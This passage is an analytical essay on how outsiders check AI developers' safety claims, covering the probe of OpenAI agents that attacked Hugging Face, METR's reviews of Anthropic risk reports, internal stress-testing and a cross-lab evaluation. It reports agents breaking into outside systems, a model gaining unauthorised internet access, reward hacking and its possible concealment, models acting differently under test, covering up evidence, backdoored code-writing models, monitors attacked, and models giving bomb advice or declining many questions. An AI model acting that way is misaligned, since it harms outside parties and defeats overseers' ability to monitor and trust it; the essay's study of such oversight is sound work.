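The list of excluded topics was longer. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure were also out of scope. The investigators agreed not to assess the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

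The investigation could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but nothing about whether OpenAI had responded adequately, which is mostly what someone deciding whether OpenAI should resume similar work would need to know. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew on the investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication or check its claims. A reader who knows only that outsiders investigated could easily assume that they had endorsed both OpenAI's response and its report.

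The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, ending on 31 July. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find the agents that attacked, but a poor way to learn about agents that had contact with them and did not join in. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators raised questions about how the company had built the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the first, bringing the total to about 1,300.

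Wijk and colleagues wrote that both extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. On the third visit, for example, they discovered that a word they had thought referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent. If they had published after the two planned days, they would have relied on a selected set of transcripts, about a fifth of those they eventually saw. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to, and less persistent investigators might not have asked.

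The reviewers also tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts were missing small parts. Other reviewers could do the same wherever a company keeps two records of the same events. This is a good check against careless omissions but a weaker one against a company determined to deceive, because OpenAI supplied both records.

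Some limits remained until the end. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and said its own researchers could not use it either, so nobody could test how it would behave in other situations. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they considered unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concluded that the result was "not exactly a complete study". That is true, but Wijk and colleagues had already described these limitations at length.

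OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. For example, it let them print at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than a hundred, and they paraphrased some of those they could not quote. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone.

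The investigators acknowledged that fear of deterring future invitations affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. Their defence is plausible, because the judgement calls they describe concern presentation, and the published findings are embarrassing for OpenAI. But readers can't tell which passages the investigators softened, and emphasis affects what people remember from a long report. An investigator with a legal power to examine incidents would not depend on invitations.

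### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations as its first embedded assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The terms differ for each organisation. The table summarises them from OpenAI's text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

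| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some staff | Only the agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; in a second assessment, how well monitoring works | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
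| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers; few published details |

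METR seems to have the most freedom in its choice of methods. Within the chosen run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though a good result there would be little evidence about other models. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

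Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This term is easy to include and valuable, because readers can learn from a refusal even if it is unexplained. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, the public would not learn of it from the report. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

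Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are precise enough for a reader to see later which ones Apollo managed to test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since a company can nearly always find a security reason for withholding something.

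OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. There is a case for requiring confirmation, because an employee's passing remark may be wrong. Requiring assessors to involve the company before they listen is harder to defend, because employees with something damaging to report are the least likely to speak on those terms, especially after the recent dismissals.

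Von Arx told the station that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be some of the best evidence of doubts staff had about a safety claim before the company published it, although employees have a reasonable interest in keeping some conversations private. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

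Goodfire will do a different kind of work, helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is mostly supplementation, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting Goodfire as a fourth independent check would overstate the amount of independent checking.

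All four assessments concern alignment and monitoring during training and internal use. As announced, none of them covers whether OpenAI's filters would stop someone from building a weapon, whether the company followed its own policies, or how it decides to release a model. Favourable reports would therefore not support OpenAI's claims on those subjects.

The scope was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not determine whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a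 mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, at least two of Apollo's four claims, the ones about tests and internal use, would go largely unexamined. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, because the assessment has two stages and OpenAI's list of what Apollo would receive was for the first.

An agreement that listed the models, training stages, dates and records for each claim would have left less room for this dispute. It could also have set out what happens when the two sides disagree. Transluce's agreement does this by letting Transluce take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. For a pilot of a few weeks, the agreement also needs a deadline for OpenAI to answer requests, because granting a request in the last week helps little more than refusing it.

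## Examining the developer's argument

Once a reviewer has the documents and data, most of the work is reading and arguing. The reviewer breaks the developer's conclusion into the claims it depends on, traces each claim to its evidence, and asks what else could explain that evidence. If the conclusion depends heavily on one claim, the reviewer repeats the test behind it or runs a different one. The reviewer then grades each disagreement by how much it matters and states what would reverse the verdict.

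METR followed most of these steps in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR received a private supporting document on 6 March, sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the finished review on 27 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the review.

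### Breaking the rating into claims

METR picked out five claims, which Anthropic had not singled out in its own text. Three form the argument: that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields, that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. The other two concerned the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and what Anthropic would have to do if it became less sure of the model's limits. METR accepted both.

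The step from "cannot do the whole job" to "low risk" is easy to overlook because it contains no fact about the model. METR agreed with the other four claims but marked this one "Uncertain". AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. Even without full automation, AI progress could then speed up enormously and bring the dangers Anthropic had described. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields. It thought this was probably true, but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to examine it in depth.

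Listing the claims also exposes loose wording. In February, Anthropic called this risk both "low" and "very low". Its choice of "low" in August looked like an increase to anyone who remembered "very low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, treated the rating as unchanged. A reviewer needs to settle which rating to examine, because "very low" requires more evidence.

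### What sixteen answers can establish

Anthropic's own tests had mostly saturated, so METR traced the argument back to the survey of 16 staff. METR obtained the survey questions and summaries of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged only the five employees who had first given a different answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of it. Anthropic had counted this person with the rest because they were "clearly answering something different". That may be true, but an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer the question.

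Anthropic had asked its staff what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. METR also noticed that the risk report left out "modest", so a reader would think the staff had ruled out more than they had.

Correcting both points would not fix the argument, because the survey's lowest answer covered everything below 50%. All sixteen respondents could have been perfectly informed, put the chance of the model soon replacing entry-level researchers at 10%, and chosen that answer, but a 10% chance is not "very low". A larger survey would have the same problem. METR recommended adding an option for below 1% or letting staff write in any percentage.

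Someone defending the rating could reply that a capable model is only the first step towards a catastrophe. People would also have to misuse it, or it would have to pursue dangerous goals of its own, and its safeguards would have to fail. A 10% chance of the capability might then mean a much smaller chance of disaster. The argument is fair but needs evidence about those later steps, and Anthropic had relied only on the model's limited capabilities.

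METR then considered why staff might have given the same answers even if the model had been more capable than Anthropic believed. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began it by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling in or out ASL-4, a level of capability and protection in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and it doubts that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially doubtful that they could judge the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

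METR called the selective follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The issue was arguably more serious, because 31% of respondents had given a worrying answer before the follow-up and at most one person had afterwards. The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, since any employee who had misread the question and wrongly chosen the lowest answer never heard from Anthropic. Sending the same clarification to the other eleven respondents would have taken little effort.

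The small sample was another minor issue, much less important than the missing answers below 50%. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and none had dissented, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Why METR agreed with the rating

METR replaced the survey with other evidence. It had run its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. This private material lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but it would not have been enough without the evidence from outside Anthropic.

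Public use can be good evidence. Take the 10% chance from the survey example, and suppose that if the model could automate a field, there would be an 80% chance of a credible report within a few months. If no report appears by then, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2.2%. METR's own test results could lower it further.

This evidence arrives only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't exist for models used only internally. A lack of public reports may also be weak evidence of what the company can do with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. His figure is rough, but a model that can't automate research for a customer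 might get much further inside the company that built it.

METR's agreement therefore supports the rating of Opus 4.6, but not the reliability of the method that produced it. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey for an unreleased model, a reviewer would have no public record to supply the missing evidence.

### Grading the disagreements

METR grades each claim separately on reasoning, information and agreement. The reasoning grade reflects whether the analysis supports the claim. The information grade reflects whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly and provided what it easily could. The agreement grade reflects whether METR thinks the claim is well supported by any evidence, including evidence from elsewhere. The table shows the grades for the main argument in the updated May review.

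| Claim | Reasoning | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the rating but rejected the argument for it. This is the most useful finding, and a single grade would have hidden it. Readers need the last column to decide whether to worry about Opus 4.6 and the first column to decide whether to rely on Anthropic's next risk report.

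However, the grades are less separate than they look. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so even a very bad argument for a true conclusion can never have a critical issue. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The grade for Anthropic's reasoning therefore depended partly on facts that Anthropic had not used. It would be clearer to grade the reasoning on the developer's own evidence alone.

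The grades also depend on which text the reviewer judges. METR (2026) published two reviews of the risk report, one of the original text and one that allowed for the corrections METR expected, and advised readers to use the review of the original. That review lists five significant issues and four minor ones, while the other lists four and three. The two issues dropped were the miscounted answer and the missing "modest", which Anthropic could fix with a few words. Fixing the remaining significant issues would have required a new survey or new arguments.

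METR did not formally list the findings that would reverse its verdict, but its reasons suggest what they would be. If the model did much better in METR's own tests, or was credibly reported to be automating a risky field, METR would lose its basis for agreeing. Reviewers who write down such conditions before publishing make it easier for readers to notice when a verdict no longer holds. In October 2025, METR had similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they came out differently.

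### How the five reviews compare

METR had reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments by November 2026. It saw very different amounts of evidence each time.

| Published | Subject | What METR had from Anthropic | Overall verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, private test evidence, answers from staff | Agreed that risk was very low | The model might hide bad intentions without writing them down |
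| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | The model might recognise when it is being tested |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Private supporting document and survey questions | Agreed that risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish the rating |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal version of the report only | Affirmed that risk was low | Questions about the method |
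| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Private report, eleven weeks of access to internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed that risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In the report that METR reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic divided its argument that Opus 4 posed a low sabotage risk into three general claims about the model and nine ways it could do harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

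METR objected that one of Anthropic's findings about reward hacking had another possible explanation. Reward hacking is when a model learns to game the scores it receives in training instead of doing the task. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cases it caught, and observed that the model mentioned reward hacking less often in its reasoning, with mentions falling at the same rate as the hacks themselves. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had not learned to conceal its behaviour. METR replied that nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to conceal its hacking, so the same observation could also fit a model that was doing so.

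METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the case depended on, and asked it to confirm or deny each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one. By the end, significant issues had fallen from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. METR added new issues during the review, so Anthropic resolved more than these totals suggest.

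In March 2026, the main disagreement was again about Anthropic's tests of whether its model was aligned. METR (2026) thought Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and concluded that there might be more of the same kind. It agreed with the overall rating, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

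Two weeks later, METR published the results of a more demanding check, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's case on sabotage relied partly on this monitoring. A reviewer can judge from a description whether a monitoring system's design makes sense, but has to attack the system to learn how easily a model could get past it.

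The review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could test whether its argument was coherent but not whether its evidence was right. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low in August. It had arranged its case as eight numbered claims, one of which was that it had considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Developers often leave that premise unstated, and stating it makes a reviewer's work easier. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about this review, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

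In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

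Anthropic stated in its public report that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" doesn't show how close the company was to a factor of two.

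METR also made its own estimate. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how hard the tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its team was not unanimous and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

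Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. In May, METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. METR graded the objection "significant", which it defines as not affecting the conclusion, but six months later the objection had become the main question. The May verdict on Opus 4.6 may still have been right, since METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. But an objection that makes little difference for one model can matter a great deal for the next, so a commissioner should carry unresolved objections forward to the next review.

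### Deference or sound claims

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time. This could mean that METR always will, or that Anthropic's ratings have been right. Telling which requires some idea of how often a careful reviewer would have disagreed.

In the running example, whose figures are invented, one claim in five is flawed and a careful reviewer passes 78% of all claims. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that the reviewer is deferential should raise it to 78% after five passes. If only one claim in fifty is flawed, and a careful reviewer never rejects a sound one, the same five passes raise it only to 52%. The first reviews may be closer to this second case. METR described the capabilities of Opus 4 as very limited, so a careful reviewer would probably have agreed that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

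The content of the reviews is more informative than their number. METR has changed its opinion in response to evidence, which a deferential expert would not do. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data. METR also pursued a question about training pressure, which a deferential expert would have been unlikely to do, and this led Anthropic to correct a safety-relevant fact.

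The November disagreement is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because it may have done Anthropic little harm. The company's chief executive had been arguing publicly that AI progress was too fast, and a finding of rapid progress supported him. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But a crossed threshold may oblige the company to strengthen its protections, and METR's suggestion that the public wording could have been more informative was unflattering.

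A reviewer can also defer more subtly, by criticising the argument freely but starting from the developer's rating and finding reasons to stay near it. METR's ratings have moved from "very low" to "low", as Anthropic's have. METR's October 2025 and May 2026 reviews attach no probability to "very low", which makes agreement easy because the two organisations could use the same words and mean different things. In the October 2025 review, METR wrote "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body.

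The reassurance that METR drew from public use has the same weakness. In March 2026 it relied partly on the absence of major incidents with Opus 4.6. But in January, an early version of that model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found this out only in August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the incident happened in a test, but knowing about it could have changed a reviewer's mind. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that claims of not having found any would be more convincing.

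Several checks could show whether a reviewer agrees with a developer on the merits or out of deference. Anthropic could send METR the evidence and the argument without the rating, and METR could record its own probability before seeing Anthropic's. This would not work for a report that is already public, but METR often receives a private draft. Someone other than the developer could also mix two test reports in with the real ones. One would contain a serious planted flaw, such as test scores that do not support a low rating, and the other would be sound, to catch reviewers who object to everything. Reviewers could also publish in advance what would change their verdict. If one of those conditions occurred and the reviewer still agreed with the developer, readers would have good evidence of deference, whatever reasons the reviewer gave.

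### AI assistants as reviewers

Reviewers increasingly face more evidence than people can read. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of the model cheating. A year later, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI agents for most of their reading.

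An assistant's finding that a model cheated is fairly easy to use, because a person can check it in the transcript. Safety verdicts often depend on a finding that nothing is wrong, which is much harder to check.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how this can go wrong. In July it used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found in it the January incident with Opus 4.6. A reviewer who checked only the agents' judgements on the transcripts they had read would not have discovered the omission.

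Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is a useful but small test, since a scan that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so the result is weaker evidence that the scan would find other kinds of incidents.

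Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not settle the matter either. If a person read 300 of them and found nothing, the true rate of incidents could still be as high as 1%, or more than four million transcripts. A better test for rare incidents is to plant fake ones. The reviewer could write a hundred of varied kinds, hide them among the real transcripts, and count how many reach a human reader. Some should be cases where a model has deleted or altered its records, because METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

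AI assistants can also examine the argument itself, with mixed results so far. In Litvak's experiment, they caught many of the planted errors, but the errors that every system missed were all omissions. Some of METR's most important objections in May were about omissions, such as the missing argument that AI research would be automated first. However, an assistant with both the survey and the risk report might well have spotted the dropped "modest", because it would only have needed to compare two texts. This suggests giving assistants specific comparisons to make and having people ask what the developer should have included.

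Language models can be unreliable at assessing a developer's argument because they often agree with whoever is asking and can favour text that they or a similar model wrote. A reviewer can test for the first tendency by giving an assistant two copies of a risk report that differ only in the risk rating, "very low" in one and "high" in the other. If the assistant's objections to the evidence change with the rating, its approval is weak evidence that the report is sound. To guard against the second tendency, the reviewer can use models from several companies and hide which system wrote the text. Models from different companies may still share blind spots, since companies train on much of the same material.

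Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, so Claude was commenting on a case for the safety of Claude models. A model with hidden bad intentions would have a reason to approve such a case, and a well-behaved one might overlook the same things as the people who trained it. Claude's approval should therefore count for very little, but its criticism can still be useful because a person can check each objection without trusting Claude.

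## Checking by colleagues and rival laboratories

Colleagues know about problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. While preparing Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, its authors spent months asking staff who would notice if a model behaved strangely, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, said this meant talking to hundreds of people. He mentioned a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe.

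Researchers at a rival laboratory can't informally question the developer's staff as an employee can, but they train similar models, have seen many of the same failures and have their own tests for them. An employee may still keep quiet about a problem to protect their career, and a rival may do so to avoid being criticized in return.

### The internal review of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose leader described its work in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The staff who test the models and build the safeguards are the first line of defence, and his team is the second, checking their work for flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires internal feedback on each report about a model's capabilities or safeguards. The team gives this feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final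 decision on release.

The team also deliberately creates misaligned models for research. In one project, it trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when told it was the following year, and further safety training did not remove the behavior. Such models are useful for checking a safety argument, because an argument that would also clear a model known to be dangerous isn't good enough.

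Two members of the team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. They had the same information as its authors, and Bowman said that the team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to the report, the reviewers doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman added that they disagreed with some of the framing.

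The authors did not accept every objection. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but they published the report with both the team's review and METR's instead of waiting for a consensus. That was a good decision, because colleagues who must agree on a text before publication tend to choose wording that hides their disagreements. The drafting and the reviews also led Anthropic to revise its list of threats and to change how it trained later models, so that their written reasoning would be easier to monitor.

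METR, the outside reviewer, also endorsed the rating, but its agreement was not fully independent because Anthropic had shown it a draft of the internal review. METR could use the draft to find weak spots it would otherwise have missed, but it also saw the team's verdict. According to METR (2026), Anthropic again shared a draft of the team's review for the 2026 report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The pilot was also an easy test of the team's willingness to object. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, and the model had been on sale since May, so no decision depended on the team's verdict. The pilot showed that colleagues can write a useful critique, but not that they would reject a rating the company needed for a launch.

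Anthropic let its technical staff in general read the full text, including the passages it removed from the public version. Other developers could copy this check with little effort, since an engineer who maintains a monitoring system will quickly spot a wrong description of it. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic also gave access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to the Claude model that reviewed its risk report.

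### What makes internal dissent useful

A reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for a launch is in much the same position as the worker in Prendergast's model, whose boss rewards agreement. A separate reporting line removes the most direct pressure to agree. Anthropic's team is separate from the authors it reviews, but it advises a chief executive who is also responsible for the company's sales. An internal team can't avoid this pressure entirely, because everyone in a company ultimately reports to the same person.

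The board is the usual way around that person, but an employee may be punished for going to it. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this credible, though outsiders can't verify it. A company can prevent this kind of dispute by stating in its confidentiality policy that telling the board something never counts as a leak.

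The company should also keep a dated written record of dissent, including the first version of each objection and the authors' reply. Without one, if an objection is dropped in a meeting, nobody can later tell whether the authors answered it or the reviewer gave up. Anthropic kept at least some of this record for Opus 4. The stress-testing team had written a separate report on the evidence that the model was below the capability threshold, and Anthropic gave it to METR. People write more cautiously when they expect strangers to read their words, so the company could keep the full record for the board and the outside reviewer and publish a shorter version.

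Protection from dismissal matters most for employees whose objections would be expensive for the company to act on. Without it, the frankest criticism may come from people who have already left. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Testing the models would not have revealed this, and a reviewer of the company would have wanted to know it before those launches.

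Former employees can speak only if their exit terms allow it. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former staff from them, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company also said it had never taken back vested shares from people who refused to sign. Even so, someone who believes they must sign to keep their shares has a strong reason to stay silent, whether or not the company would enforce that condition.

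### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, and a companion paper (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's. Both companies reached the models through the public interface for software developers. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the other company's dangerous requests would reach them.

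| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, ability to undermine oversight | Obeying higher-priority instructions, resisting attempts to get round training, false statements, scheming |
| Model's private reasoning | Not available for the tests | Visible, and quoted in the paper |
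| Favourable findings | o3 was as well aligned as the Claude models, or better | Claude was among the best at following higher-priority instructions |
| Unfavourable findings | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with plainly harmful requests; every model but o3 tended to flatter users | Claude declined up to 70% of questions in tests of false statements, and resisted some attacks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

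Anthropic did most of its testing with an AI agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. The agent started from 250 short instructions, invented scenarios and played the user in long conversations with each model. A second copy of Claude scored roughly 1,250 conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks when a background instruction encouraged cooperation. In most cases they complied with a simple request, though sometimes the agent needed a flimsy excuse or several tries.

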